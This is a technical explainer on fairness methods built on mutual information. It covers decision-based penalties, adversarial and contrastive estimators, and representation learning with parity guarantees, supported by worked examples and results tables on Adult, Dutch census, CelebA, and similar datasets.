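The prejudice remover equalises the groups' average predicted probabilities, but this does not guarantee equal selection rates when the firm turns those probabilities into decisions. Suppose that in group A, 400 applicants have a predicted probability of 0.6 and the other 100 have 0.1. In group B, 400 have a probability of 0.4 and 100 have 0.9. The average is 0.5 in both groups, so the penalty is zero. If the firm selects everyone above 0.5, it selects 400 people from A and 100 from B. The selection rates are 80% and 20%, and the mutual information between decision and group is 0.28 bits.

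The penalty would be right if the firm selected people at random according to their predicted probabilities, so that someone with a probability of 0.6 was selected six times out of ten. But a threshold of, say, 0.5 always selects that person and always rejects someone with a probability of 0.4, so selection rates can differ between groups with the same average probability.

In a later paper, Kamishima and colleagues call independence under the model's probabilities "model-based independence" and independence of the final decisions "actual independence". The two differ because of thresholds and model bias. Model bias arises when a model makes assumptions about how features are distributed that do not hold for real people, as naive Bayes does. The prejudice remover avoids model bias by averaging over real records, so only the threshold causes a difference.

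To fix this, they calculated the penalty from the decisions, replacing each probability with 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. They compared the two penalties on a version of *Adult* with 15,696 records, 23.5% of them for people with high incomes. The ordinary logistic regression in this comparison did not use sex as an input.

| Method | Accuracy | Share predicted "high" | Parity gap | Normalised mutual information |
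|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.2% | 18.5% | 0.172 | 0.045 |
| Penalty on probabilities | 81.4% | 5.0% | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| Penalty on decisions | 82.8% | 24.1% | 0.008 | 0.00007 |

Penalising the decisions nearly eliminated the dependence, and accuracy was slightly higher than with the original penalty. The third column shows that the original penalty had made favourable predictions rare, so that 98.6% of them were correct but the model found only 21% of the high earners.

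A parity gap looks small when few people receive the favourable prediction. Assuming women make up a third of these records, as they do in *Adult* as a whole, ordinary logistic regression predicted a high income for about 24% of men and 7% of women. The original penalty reduced these rates to about 7% and 1%. The gap shrank by two thirds, but the ratio between the rates grew from about 3.4 to more than 5 because women lost a larger share of their favourable predictions than men did.

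Results were less favorable on a second dataset, 60,420 records from the Dutch census, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high-income occupation. The original penalty reduced the parity gap between men and women only slightly, from 0.171 to 0.161, while accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.0%. The penalty on decisions reduced the gap to 0.001, but accuracy fell to 71.6%, and the model predicted a high-income occupation for 63.5% of people when only 47.6% had one.

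A penalty on decisions is also harder to optimise than one on probabilities. A tiny change in a weight usually changes no decisions, but occasionally it flips one. The penalty therefore has no useful gradient, which training algorithms normally use to work out which way to adjust the weights. Kamishima and colleagues used Powell's method, which searches without gradients, and they name computing time as an unsolved problem.

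Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, use kernel density estimation, which replaces each person's score with a narrow bell curve centred on it. The total area of these curves above the threshold approximates the share of people selected and changes smoothly as the weights change. A training algorithm can therefore follow the gradient of a fairness measure based on decisions.

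### Separate thresholds for each group

Kamishima and colleagues also tried changing only the thresholds, without changing the training. They adapted reject option-based classification, which lowers the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raises it by the same amount for the other group. In their version, the two thresholds can move by different amounts.

The procedure first trains a separate classifier for each group. It then takes a candidate selection rate and finds the threshold in each group that produces it. At a rate of 50%, for example, the hiring firm would take the 250 highest-scoring applicants from each group. The procedure repeats this for every possible rate and keeps the pair of thresholds that best fits the recorded outcomes. Changing a threshold has the same effect as adding a constant to a group's scores, so the procedure also works for models that produce no probabilities,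 such as support vector machines.

On *Adult*, logistic regression with separate thresholds beat both penalties, with 84.0% accuracy and a parity gap of 0.000. On the Dutch data, its accuracy was 77.8% and its gap −0.001, compared with 71.6% and 0.001 for the penalty on decisions. This is expected when the scores rank people well within each group. Once the selection rate is fixed, taking the highest scorers is the most accurate choice, whereas training with a penalty requires a difficult optimisation to find an equally good solution.

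The search does not fix the selection rate, and on *Adult* it predicted a high income for only 16.9% of people. Some decision-makers have a fixed number of places, such as a university with a set intake. Kamishima and colleagues therefore ran a version that had to predict a high income for 23.5% of people, the share recorded in the data, and its accuracy was 83.3%.

With separate thresholds, two applicants with the same score can receive different decisions because they belong to different groups, so the use of S is obvious. The prejudice remover's separate weights can have the same effect, but it is harder to notice.

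### Accuracy on fair labels

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, as with the harsh supervisors, a loss of accuracy could mean that the model has become worse or that it has stopped copying the bias. Researchers cannot tell which from real data, because nobody has the unbiased labels. Kamishima and colleagues therefore generated data for which they knew both the biased and the unbiased labels.

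Each artificial person has 20 yes-or-no features. A weighted sum of 18 of them, plus a little noise, determines the fair label, which is positive for the top half. The other two features determine the group in a similar way, so the fair label is independent of S. The biased label uses all 20 features, including the two tied to the group. Kamishima and colleagues trained each model on the biased labels alone and averaged the results over 100 pairs of datasets, with 10,000 people in each.

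| Method | Accuracy on fair labels | Accuracy on biased labels | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.4% | 98.4% | 0.189 |
| Penalty on probabilities | 92.0% | 92.8% | 0.033 |
| Penalty on decisions | 90.6% | 92.4% | 0.020 |
| Separate thresholds | 92.2% | 93.3% | 0.012 |

The original penalty raised the model's accuracy on the fair labels by 2.6 points and lowered it on the biased labels by 5.6 points. Someone with only the biased labels would have seen only the drop. This is the best experimental evidence that a fall in measured accuracy under an independence penalty need not be a real loss.

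However, the improvement is modest. Logistic regression can match the labels it is trained on 98.4% of the time, so a model trained on the fair labels would presumably come close to that. The penalty made up less than a third of the difference between that level and the unpenalized model. Less dependence also did not always mean better predictions. The model with the penalty on decisions had a smaller gap than the model with the penalty on probabilities, but it matched the fair labels less often.

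Kamishima and colleagues also made the fair label independent of S, which builds Friedler and colleagues' disputed "we're all equal" assumption into the design. If the fair labels had differed between groups, removing all dependence between the predictions and S could have moved the predictions away from those labels. The bias entered through two features that had no bearing on the fair label, so a model could correct individual predictions by giving those features less weight. A model could not make this correction if supervisors failed capable people from one group at random, because the features would not reflect that bias.

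### Continuous scores

Insurers set premiums and lenders set credit limits, so their models output numbers that may never become a yes or no. Every score may then be unique, and counting how many members of each group received a given score becomes useless. Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, avoid the problem by turning the calculation around. They start from

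I(R;S) = H(S) − H(S|R),

in which training cannot change H(S), because it depends only on the sizes of the groups. A second classifier can estimate the remaining uncertainty, H(S|R), by predicting the group from the score. If ρ(s_i|r_i) is the probability that this classifier assigns to person i's true group, then

H(S|R) ≈ −(1/n) Σ log ρ(s_i|r_i).

If the scores contain no information about the group, the classifier's best prediction for the probability of each group is its share of the population, and the mutual information estimate is zero.

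The estimate depends on the second classifier being good enough. In the earlier example, where scores are 30, 50 or 70, group A mostly scores 50 and group B mostly scores 30 or 70. If the classifier's predicted probability of group B can only rise steadily or fall steadily with the score, it finds no trend and assigns everyone a probability of 50%. The estimated mutual information is then zero, although the true value is 0.28 bits. A classifier that is also given the square of the score can detect that extreme scores point to group B. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge in their companion paper on measurement that it is hard to tell whether a classifier fails to predict the group because the score is fair or because the classifier is weak.

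To use the estimate as a penalty, the training algorithm has to refit the second classifier every time the scores change. If that classifier were an ordinary logistic regression, every training step would need its own optimisation. Steinberg and colleagues instead use a least-squares classifier, whose best weights can be calculated directly from a formula. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of people, while the time for the penalties they compare it with, by Berk and colleagues, grows with the square of that number.

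They tested linear regression with this penalty on two datasets. The first covers 1,994 US communities. The model predicts violent crime, and the protected group is communities that are more than half Black. Using squares and products of the inputs in the second classifier gave the best balance of accuracy and independence. A purely linear second classifier did badly because it was too simple to estimate the remaining uncertainty properly. The second dataset is a sample of 5,000 law students, and the model predicts their grades. The linear version was mostly adequate there.

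The same method works for separation. If the second classifier receives both the score and the recorded outcome, its improvement in predicting the protected attribute over a classifier that receives only the outcome is an estimate of I(R;S|Y).

### Two classifiers in competition

The estimate also explains an older family of methods called adversarial debiasing. These train a predictor, which estimates the outcome, against an adversary, which tries to infer the group from the predictor's output. Training rewards the predictor when the adversary fails. A failing adversary means a high H(S|R), so this training approximately minimises mutual information. *Fair classification using mutual information and kernel density estimation*, a thesis from the South Korean university KAIST, presents this as a theoretical interpretation of the adversarial methods. It adds that training with kernel density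 estimation is more stable than training with many of them.

Kang and colleagues tried to make the estimate more exact in *INFOFAIR*, their method for several protected attributes at once. If q(S|Ŷ) is the second classifier's probability for each group, then

I(Ŷ;S) = H(S) + E[log q(S|Ŷ)] + E[log P(Ŷ,S)/(P(Ŷ)q(S|Ŷ))],

where E is the average over people. The first two terms are the estimate described above. The third measures the classifier's error, and is zero when its probabilities are exactly right. Without the third term, Kang and colleagues note, the method reduces to adversarial debiasing.

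To estimate the third term, they train another classifier to distinguish real pairs of output and group from pairs in which the second classifier supplied the group. If the two kinds of pair look alike, the second classifier's probabilities are right. Their version of this correction adds a number that depends on the output to one that depends on the group. This sum cannot represent a link between output and group, so it would not correct the linear classifier in the example of 30, 50 and 70. However, the second classifier can be a neural network, which may not need correcting.

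The results were reasonable when sex was the only protected attribute. Kang and colleagues measured the average difference between groups in the rates of each predicted label. On *Adult*, it fell from 0.066 to 0.047, and accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.6%. On the Dutch data, it fell from 0.119 to 0.068, and accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.7%.

The method was designed for combined attributes, but its results for them were weaker. With sex and race together, the average difference on *Adult* fell from 0.083 to 0.082. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, it fell from 0.234 to 0.231, while accuracy dropped from 97.2% to 87.7%. The only clear improvement was on the Dutch data, with sex and marital status, where the difference fell from 0.172 to 0.128, though two of the rival methods did slightly better.

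Adversarial debiasing and one other method reached a difference of exactly zero in every test by giving everyone the same label. How Kang and colleagues chose their models may have contributed to this. For each method, they kept the trained model that reduced bias most on a separate set of data, and no model can beat a constant prediction by that standard.

### Several attributes and more than two classes

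In April 2026, Monnier and colleagues returned to the simpler estimate of 2012. Their framework, MIFair, averages predicted probabilities within each group, as the prejudice remover does, but allows any number of groups and outcomes. For eight groups and three outcomes, the algorithm fills in a table with 24 cells. Each cell holds the predicted probabilities of one outcome, summed over the members of one group and divided by the number of people in the batch. Applying the mutual information formula to this table gives the penalty.

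This approach avoids training a second classifier, which Monnier and colleagues consider resource-intensive and potentially unstable. It requires enough people from every group in each batch of training data. It also has the same weakness as the original penalty, because equal average probabilities do not guarantee equal decisions. When Monnier and colleagues checked the decisions in their tests, however, the gaps between groups had shrunk along with the penalty.

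MIFair can be used for different fairness criteria by changing which variable's dependence on S is penalised. For independence, the variable is the prediction. For equal opportunity, the half of separation that concerns people with a positive outcome, it is the prediction among those people only. For equal accuracy, it is whether the prediction is correct.

On the *Adult* dataset, Monnier and colleagues combined sex, race and relationship status, each with two values, into eight groups that ranged from 2% to 48% of the records. They trained a small neural network with penalties of increasing strength. Under the independence criterion, the gap between every pair of groups eventually fell below 0.2, with a limited loss of accuracy. Accuracy averaged equally across the groups fell less than overall accuracy.

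Monnier and colleagues follow common practice in accepting a gap of up to 0.2, but this limit is lenient. The hiring firm with selection rates of 60% and 40% would just meet it. The income records in *Adult* would too, since the gap between men and women is 0.19.

The results for equal opportunity were weaker, especially for the non-white groups, because only about a quarter of the records have a positive outcome, which made the estimates for small groups unreliable. When Monnier and colleagues penalised unequal accuracy instead, the parity gaps hardly narrowed and some gaps in equal opportunity widened.

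They also tested a model with three outcomes on CelebA, a collection of 202,600 photographs of celebrities' faces. The model classified hair as blond, brown or black, and the protected attributes were sex and whether the dataset's labels described the person as chubby. The strongest penalty reduced the mutual information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%. The images themselves contain the information in S, so deleting a column could not remove it.

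The last comparison was with Cho and colleagues' kernel density method, on *Adult* with 20 groups formed from sex and race. As well as mutual information, Monnier and colleagues report the total parity deviation, which adds up the differences between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. Some of their figures for moderate penalties look like misprints. One pairs a mutual information of 0.32 with a total deviation of 0.021, which is mathematically impossible. The figures at 90% of the maximum penalty are plausible:

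| Method | Accuracy | Total parity deviation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.6% | 1.10 | 0.0283 |
| Monnier and colleagues | 78.8% | 0.191 | 0.0045 |
| Cho and colleagues | 60.2% | 0.081 | 0.0054 |

Both methods lose a lot of accuracy at this strength. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time. MIFair is only slightly more accurate than that, and the kernel density method is much less accurate.

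The two measures of dependence also rank the methods differently. MIFair has the lower mutual information, but its total parity deviation is more than twice that of the other method. One likely reason is that mutual information weights each group by its size, while the total deviation counts all 20 groups equally.

A group's size can greatly affect the mutual information. Suppose a group makes up 1% of applicants and has a selection rate of 30%, while everyone else has a rate of 50%. The gap is 20 points, as in the hiring example, but the mutual information is only 0.0012 bits, about a twenty-fifth of the value in that example. A mutual information penalty therefore penalizes a model only slightly for a gap that affects a small minority.

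## Removing group information from a learned representation

The penalties described so far constrain one model at a time, but often one organisation prepares data that many others use. A job board might turn each applicant's CV into a short list of numbers, called a representation, Z, and supply it to hundreds of firms that each train their own model. The board cannot add a fairness penalty to every firm's training, but it can design Z to carry little information about group membership, S. If Z reveals almost nothing about S, a firm that relies on Z alone cannot make decisions that depend much on S, even if it tries to.

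### Why later processing cannot add information

This claim rests on the data-processing inequality. If a predictor sees only Z, then

I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(Z;S).

The proof splits the information that Z and Ŷ together carry about S in two ways:

I(Z,Ŷ;S) = I(Z;S) + I(Ŷ;S|Z) = I(Ŷ;S) + I(Z;S|Ŷ).

The predictor computes Ŷ from Z, perhaps with some random noise unrelated to S. Among people with the same Z, the decision therefore says nothing more about their group, and I(Ŷ;S|Z) is zero. What remains is

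I(Ŷ;S) = I(Z;S) − I(Z;S|Ŷ),

and the last term cannot be negative, which gives the inequality.

Suppose Z is the score from the earlier example, which is 30, 50 or 70 and carries 0.28 bits about group. A threshold of 60 selects 10% of group A and 40% of group B, and these decisions carry 0.09 bits. They lose the rest because the threshold treats scores of 30 and 50 alike. If a firm instead selected only people with a score of 50, it would take 80% of A and 20% of B, and its decisions would carry the full 0.28 bits, the most that any rule based on Z can carry.

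The inequality fails if the predictor has another source of information. For example, a firm that adds applicants' addresses to the job board's numbers can bring back the group information the board removed.

### What the encoder should keep

A representation that gave everyone the same numbers would satisfy any limit on I(Z;S), so the encoder, the model that turns X into Z, also needs a reason to keep useful information. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, start from the usual objective:

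maximise I(Z;Y) subject to I(Z;S) ≤ δ,

or, as a single quantity, maximise I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;S), where a larger β puts more weight on removing group information.

The two parts conflict when recorded outcomes differ between groups. In the hiring example, 80% of group A and 40% of group B passed the work trial, so the trial result carries 0.125 bits of information about group membership. By the data-processing inequality, any representation that predicts the result perfectly must carry at least that much.

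Gupta and colleagues therefore replace I(Z;Y) with I(Z;Y|S), the information that Z carries about the outcome within each group. This rewards the encoder for distinguishing strong applicants from weak ones in the same group, but not for using group membership to predict the outcome. In their tests on *Adult*, the conditional version sharply narrowed the parity gap with only a slight loss of accuracy, while the original version lost more accuracy when used to narrow the gap.

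The conditional version can fail when the features predict the outcome only in combination with S. Suppose a high test score predicts success in group A and failure in group B, and the two patterns cancel out overall. The objective then rewards a representation that contains the score, although a predictor that sees only Z cannot use it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this case and justify using the conditional version by its results.

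### Estimates from below

Calculating I(Z;S) exactly requires the distribution of Z in each group, which is rarely available when Z consists of many continuous numbers. Training therefore relies on estimates, which may be upper or lower bounds. Only an upper bound limits how much group information Z can contain. If a lower bound is 0.01 bits, the true value for two equally sized groups could still be as high as 1 bit, so minimising a lower bound may only make the information harder for the estimator to detect.

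In adversarial training, an adversary predicts the group S from the representation Z. Its average log loss is at least H(S|Z), so subtracting the loss from H(S) gives only a lower bound on I(Z;S). A more powerful classifier may therefore recover group information that the adversary missed.

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, proposed another estimator, known as MINE. It trains a neural network T to assign a number to each pair of a representation and a group, using a formula due to Donsker and Varadhan:

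I(Z;S) = max over T of { E_real[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T] }.

The first average is over pairs of each person's representation and their own group. The second is over pairs that match each person's representation with the group of someone chosen at random, which breaks any link between representation and group.

If Z is the hiring firm's decision, the best T assigns ln 1.2 to the two common pairs (selected from A, rejected from B) and ln 0.8 to the other two. The average of T over the real pairs is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.020. The average of e^T over the shuffled pairs is 1, and its logarithm is zero, so the formula gives 0.020 nats, or 0.029 bits, as before. A poorly trained network that assigned 0.1 and −0.1 instead would give 0.015 nats. No other T gives a higher value than the best one.

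Belghazi and colleagues prove that with enough data and a suitable network, the estimate can come as close as desired to the true value. In simulations with 20-dimensional variables, MINE was much more accurate than a standard method based on nearest neighbours. The proof assumes that training finds the best network of its kind, but *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (2025) notes that theory does not yet show whether it does.

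### Estimates from above

Because the encoder computes Z from X, perhaps with added noise, the splitting argument used above also gives

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S).

The simplest upper bound drops the last term and limits everything that Z reveals about a person:

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) ≤ E[ KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) ].

Here q(z|x) is the distribution from which the encoder draws Z for a person with features x, and p(z) is any fixed distribution, usually a standard normal. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. If q(z|x) and p(z) are both normal, a short formula gives the divergence, and computing the bound doesn't require an adversary.

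Minimizing this variational upper bound limits I(Z;S), but it also penalizes useful information. The bound exceeds I(Z;S) by at least I(Z;X|S), the information Z contains about people within their groups, which includes the information an employer wants. A representation that encoded job experience and nothing about group would still incur a large penalty.

A tighter bound keeps the second term. Since that term is subtracted, a lower bound on I(Z;X|S) gives an upper bound on I(Z;S). One option is to train a decoder that reconstructs the features from Z and S, but then the bound is only as good as the reconstruction. Gupta and colleagues use a contrastive estimate, which requires no reconstruction. A scoring function f receives a person's features and group and has to pick out that person's representation from M candidates, all from the same group:

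I(Z;X|S) ≥ E ln [ e^f(z,x,s) / ( (1/M) Σ e^f(z_j,x,s) ) ].

The ratio inside the logarithm cannot exceed M, so with M = 100 candidates the estimate is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If Z contains more information than that about individuals, the upper bound on I(Z;S) is looser than necessary but still valid.

In practice the guarantee is weaker, for two reasons. First, Gupta and colleagues doubled the weight on the subtracted term in their experiments because this worked better. With exact estimates, the penalty becomes I(Z;S) − I(Z;X|S), which can be far below I(Z;S) and so is no longer an upper bound on it. Second, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* that drawing the candidates from the same dataset tends to overestimate I(Z;X|S), which makes I(Z;S) look smaller than it is.

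### From information to a parity gap

A regulator or employer will usually want a limit on the gap in selection rates, but the data-processing inequality gives only a limit on mutual information, in bits or nats. Gupta and colleagues prove a theorem that converts the information limit into a limit on the gap for every predictor that uses only Z.

Let Δ be the predictor's parity gap, π the share of people in group A, and V the total difference between the two groups' distributions of Z:

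V = ∫ |p(z|A) − p(z|B)| dz.

A predictor selects people with a given z at some rate between 0 and 1, so its gap cannot exceed V. Next, I(Z;S) is the average KL divergence of each group's distribution from the overall distribution. The overall distribution is a mixture of the two, which places it at a distance of (1 − π)V from group A's and πV from group B's. Finally, a known inequality states that two distributions at distance v have a KL divergence of at least f(v), where f is an increasing function close to v²/2 when v is small. Together these steps give

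I(Z;S) ≥ π f((1 − π)Δ) + (1 − π) f(πΔ).

For small gaps, the right-hand side is about π(1 − π)Δ²/2. With two equal groups and a gap of 20 percentage points, it is 0.005 nats. If a representation contains less information about group membership than this, any firm that uses it is guaranteed a gap below 20 points.

The theorem is correct, but its condition is stricter than necessary. The hiring firm's decisions have a gap of exactly 20 points and carry 0.020 nats, four times the theorem's threshold. The extra strictness comes from the first step. V adds the differences in frequency for values of z that are more common in A to those for values more common in B, and the two totals are equal. A predictor can widen its gap by selecting people with one kind of value, but selecting people with the other kind narrows it. The gap therefore cannot exceed V/2, and the theorem still holds with 2Δ in place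 of Δ. This raises the threshold for a 20-point gap to 0.020 nats, almost exactly the amount in the hiring example.

With more than two groups, the condition becomes I(Z;S) ≥ f(αΔ), where α is the share of the smallest group. If that group makes up 2% of the population, ruling out a 20-point gap requires I(Z;S) to be below 0.000008 nats, which is too small to verify on an ordinary dataset.

Gupta and colleagues tested their method on *Adult*, with sex as the protected attribute, and on Heritage Health, a dataset of about 51,000 patients. The Heritage Health task is to predict an index of illness related to ten-year survival, with age in nine bands as the protected attribute. Each encoder reduced a person's data to eight numbers. They trained new classifiers on these numbers and recorded the average accuracy and the largest parity gap over five runs. They repeated this at many penalty strengths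 to get a curve of accuracy against parity gap, then summarised the curve as a single score, where higher is better and the maximum is 1.

| Method | How it limits group information | *Adult* | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Contrastive upper bound | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| MIFR | Variational upper bound and adversary | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| CVIB | Upper bound with reconstruction | 0.182 | 0.191 |
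| LAFTR | Adversary | 0.155 | Not applicable |
| MaxEnt-ARL | Adversary | 0.144 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | Adversary | 0.087 | 0.156 |

All three methods with an upper bound beat all three that relied on an adversary alone. This matches what the theory predicts, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound because the methods also differ in what they try to preserve.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that their approach answers the well-known objection to demographic parity that a firm can equalise selection rates by choosing the best applicants from group A and random applicants from group B. They say nobody can apply such unequal rules if Z does not reveal the group.

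That is true of the firms that receive Z, but the encoder could still do it. Suppose it gives a mark of 1 to half of each group, choosing the strongest applicants in A and random applicants in B. The mark is independent of group, so I(Z;S) is zero, yet every firm that selects on it will pick strong applicants from A and random ones from B. A limit on I(Z;S) alone does not discourage this, but the term I(Z;Y|S) does, because it rewards useful information in both groups.

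### Guarantees with a stated confidence

Even a valid upper bound is an average over the population, and the board can estimate it only from a sample. Luo and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold on new data. Their method, FRG, lets the user choose the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ.

The procedure first sets aside part of the training data. On the rest, it trains an encoder to preserve the features while keeping an estimate of the worst-case gap below ε. It then trains a separate adversary to predict S from Z. This adversary stands in for the worst possible firm, because for two groups

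Δ = |Cov(Ŷ,S)| / Var(S),

so the predictor with the widest parity gap is the one whose output varies most closely with S. In the last step, the procedure measures the adversary's gap on the data it set aside and uses a Student's t-test to calculate an upper confidence limit. If the limit is below ε, the user receives the encoder. Otherwise the result is "No Solution Found", and the procedure does not try another encoder, since repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

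Luo and colleagues tested FRG with δ = 0.1 on three datasets and trained every method on 20 random training sets.

| Dataset | People | Protected attribute | Gaps allowed (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adult* | 41,000 | Sex | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Heritage Health | 55,000 | Sex | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| California incomes, 2018 | 195,000 | Marital status, five groups | 0.16 to 0.48 |

Luo and colleagues report that FRG kept the gap within the limit in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs. Each of the six earlier methods either broke the limit too often or predicted less well. Gupta and colleagues' method was among those that met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data.

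Twenty runs are few for checking a 10% failure rate, since a method that failed 20% of the time would still show two or fewer failures in about a fifth of such tests. The guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary, so it has the same weakness as estimates from below. Strict limits also make predictions worse. On *Adult*, with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, the best result had an AUC of 0.59. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner, and guessing gives 0.5.

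This main version does not use mutual information. Luo and colleagues also built a variant based on Gupta's theorem, which removes the need for a perfect adversary. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.2 on *Adult*, the variant had to keep I(Z;S) below 0.0044 nats. This constraint pushed the gap close to zero, far below the 0.2 limit, and worsened the predictions. Luo and colleagues concluded that the approach was impractical.

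The sharper form of the theorem would avoid part of that excess caution by setting the limit at 0.018 nats. The variant also relied on the wasteful upper bound that penalises all information about a person, so even with that limit it would probably have removed more information than necessary.

Luo and colleagues also argue that the theorem is too strict by citing a plot from the 2021 paper, where a representation with about 0.035 nats produced a gap of only 0.15. They infer that 0.035 nats is enough to keep the gap to 0.15, though the theorem requires 0.0025. But the plot shows the gap for only one classifier, and a guarantee has to cover every classifier that uses the representation. At 0.035 nats, the sharper theorem allows a gap of up to 0.28.

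### Limiting every value of the representation

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when Z reveals the group of a few people. Suppose one value of Z occurs for 2% of group A and for nobody in group B, and the other values have the same relative frequencies in both groups. I(Z;S) is then only about 0.010 bits, although anyone with that value must belong to group A.

Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, therefore set a limit for every value z separately. In its standard form, the limit is

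χ² = Σ (P(s|z) − P(s))² / P(s) ≤ ε²,

which compares the mix of groups among people with that value to the mix in the whole population. The revealing value above has a χ² of 1. With two equal groups and ε = 0.2, each value of Z must have between 40% and 60% of its people from group A. No predictor can then have a parity gap wider than 20 points, so in this case ε is itself a limit on the gap. A limit on every value also implies a limit on the average, but not the reverse.

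The stricter condition is easier to work with. When ε is small, mutual information is close to a weighted squared distance, so designing Z reduces to finding the largest singular value of a matrix, which is a routine calculation. The encoder does not need anyone's group or outcome as input, as long as the designer knows how both are related to the features.

So far this is theory with one small example, and its main assumption is very restrictive. The features X must have exactly as many possible values as there are groups, so with two groups X can take only two values, such as yes or no. Zamani and colleagues expect that existing techniques can relax this assumption.

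The approximation also becomes inaccurate quickly as ε grows. In their example, the features carry 0.0095 nats about the task. At ε = 0.05, the formula gives 0.0128 nats for Z, which violates the data-processing inequality. At ε = 0.01, it gives 0.0005 nats, which the inequality allows. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) applies the same kind of approximation to separation.

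### Image and text encoders

Large pretrained encoders are the clearest case of one representation with many users. CLIP, for example, maps images and captions into a shared space, and developers use it for image classification tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do.

*FairLLaVA* (2026) adds a mutual information penalty to a model that answers questions about images. It averages the model's internal states over several layers, trains a classifier to predict sex, race or age from the average, and fine-tunes a small part of the system to remove what the classifier finds. This again estimates a lower bound on the mutual information. *FairEnc* (2026), which detects the eye disease glaucoma from images and text, rejects lower bounds such as MINE for this purpose. It compares CLUB, which is designed to give an upper bound, with its own estimator based on a learned dictionary, and reports that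 the dictionary version removed sensitive information more effectively and more stably. CLUB models the distribution of one variable given the other, and its estimate may fall below the true value if that model is poor.

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) reports results for FairerCLIP, a related method, on a version of CLIP. FairerCLIP pushes embeddings towards independence from S by minimising the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, according to *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026). With suitable settings, this measure of dependence is, like mutual information, zero only under independence, but it is computed directly from comparisons between pairs of people and needs no trained adversary. The gaps below compare groups among images with the same true label, and F1 measures accuracy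 by balancing missed cases against false alarms.

| Dataset | Method | F1 | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Original CLIP | 60.7 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| CelebA | FairerCLIP | 56.6 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| FACET | Original CLIP | 59.2 | 9.3 | 48.9 |
| FACET | FairerCLIP | 50.7 | 8.9 | 47.2 |

On CelebA, the largest gap shrank by more than a quarter, but F1 fell by four points. On FACET, another image dataset of people, F1 fell by twice as much and the gaps hardly changed. One reason may be that these gaps measure separation, which independence between the embeddings and S does not guarantee.

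### The same quantity as a measure of privacy

Privacy researchers have long studied the job board's problem, with a secret in place of the protected attribute. They too want to publish useful data while limiting what it reveals about S, and they call I(Z;S) the leakage. Zamani and colleagues point out that perfect privacy and perfect demographic parity are the same condition, I(Z;S) = 0. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) treats the limit I(Z;S) ≤ ε as both a privacy constraint and a fairness constraint, and shows that allowing a little leakage can make the representation more useful.

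Results can therefore be carried over between privacy and fairness research. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (Datta, Sen and Tschantz, 2018) translates Dwork and Naor's impossibility theorem about privacy into one about fairness, which implies that no system can ensure equal outcomes across arbitrary subgroups.

The two aims remain different because privacy often concerns what an observer knows, while discrimination concerns what a decision-maker does. A firm might infer an applicant's group from Z and ignore it, which harms privacy but may leave selection rates equal. Another firm might select on a number without knowing that it is more common in group A, so its selection rates differ even though it has learned nothing about anyone's group. Datta and colleagues express this as a difference between two kinds of probability. Discrimination depends on actual frequencies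 in a population, whereas an observer's knowledge depends on the observer's beliefs. Mutual information calculated from real frequencies describes an observer who already knows how Z and S are related. A low value therefore protects against both problems, but a high value shows only that they are possible.

The aims can also conflict, since estimating I(Z;S) normally requires knowing each person's group, which people may not want to disclose. Zhu and Wang (2022), in *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*, estimate the missing attribute from related features. On *Adult*, they use age, relationship and marital status to build a stand-in for sex, apply MINE to keep it separate from the rest of the representation, and then penalise correlation between the stand-in and the predictions. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) does something similar for text encoders, using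 written profiles to find which directions in the representation to erase. Both methods avoid asking people for their group, but they still infer it, or something close to it, from other information those people have disclosed.

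## What a low measured value shows

A firm that trains a model with a penalty on mutual information, or buys a representation with group information removed, will usually report a small but nonzero mutual information. The same value can correspond to very different gaps in selection rates, because mutual information gives small groups little weight.

### The same gap in a smaller group

Suppose the hiring firm still selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, but group B now makes up 5% of applicants instead of half. The parity gap is still 20 percentage points. The overall selection rate is 59%, so the entropy of the decision is 0.9765 bits, and the average entropy within the groups is 0.9710 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.0055 bits, compared with 0.029 bits when the groups were the same size.

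For a small gap Δ, a minority share p and an overall selection rate r, the mutual information is roughly

I(Ŷ;S) ≈ p(1−p)Δ² / (2r(1−r)) nats.

When the minority share p falls from 50% to 5%, the factor p(1−p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in the measured value.

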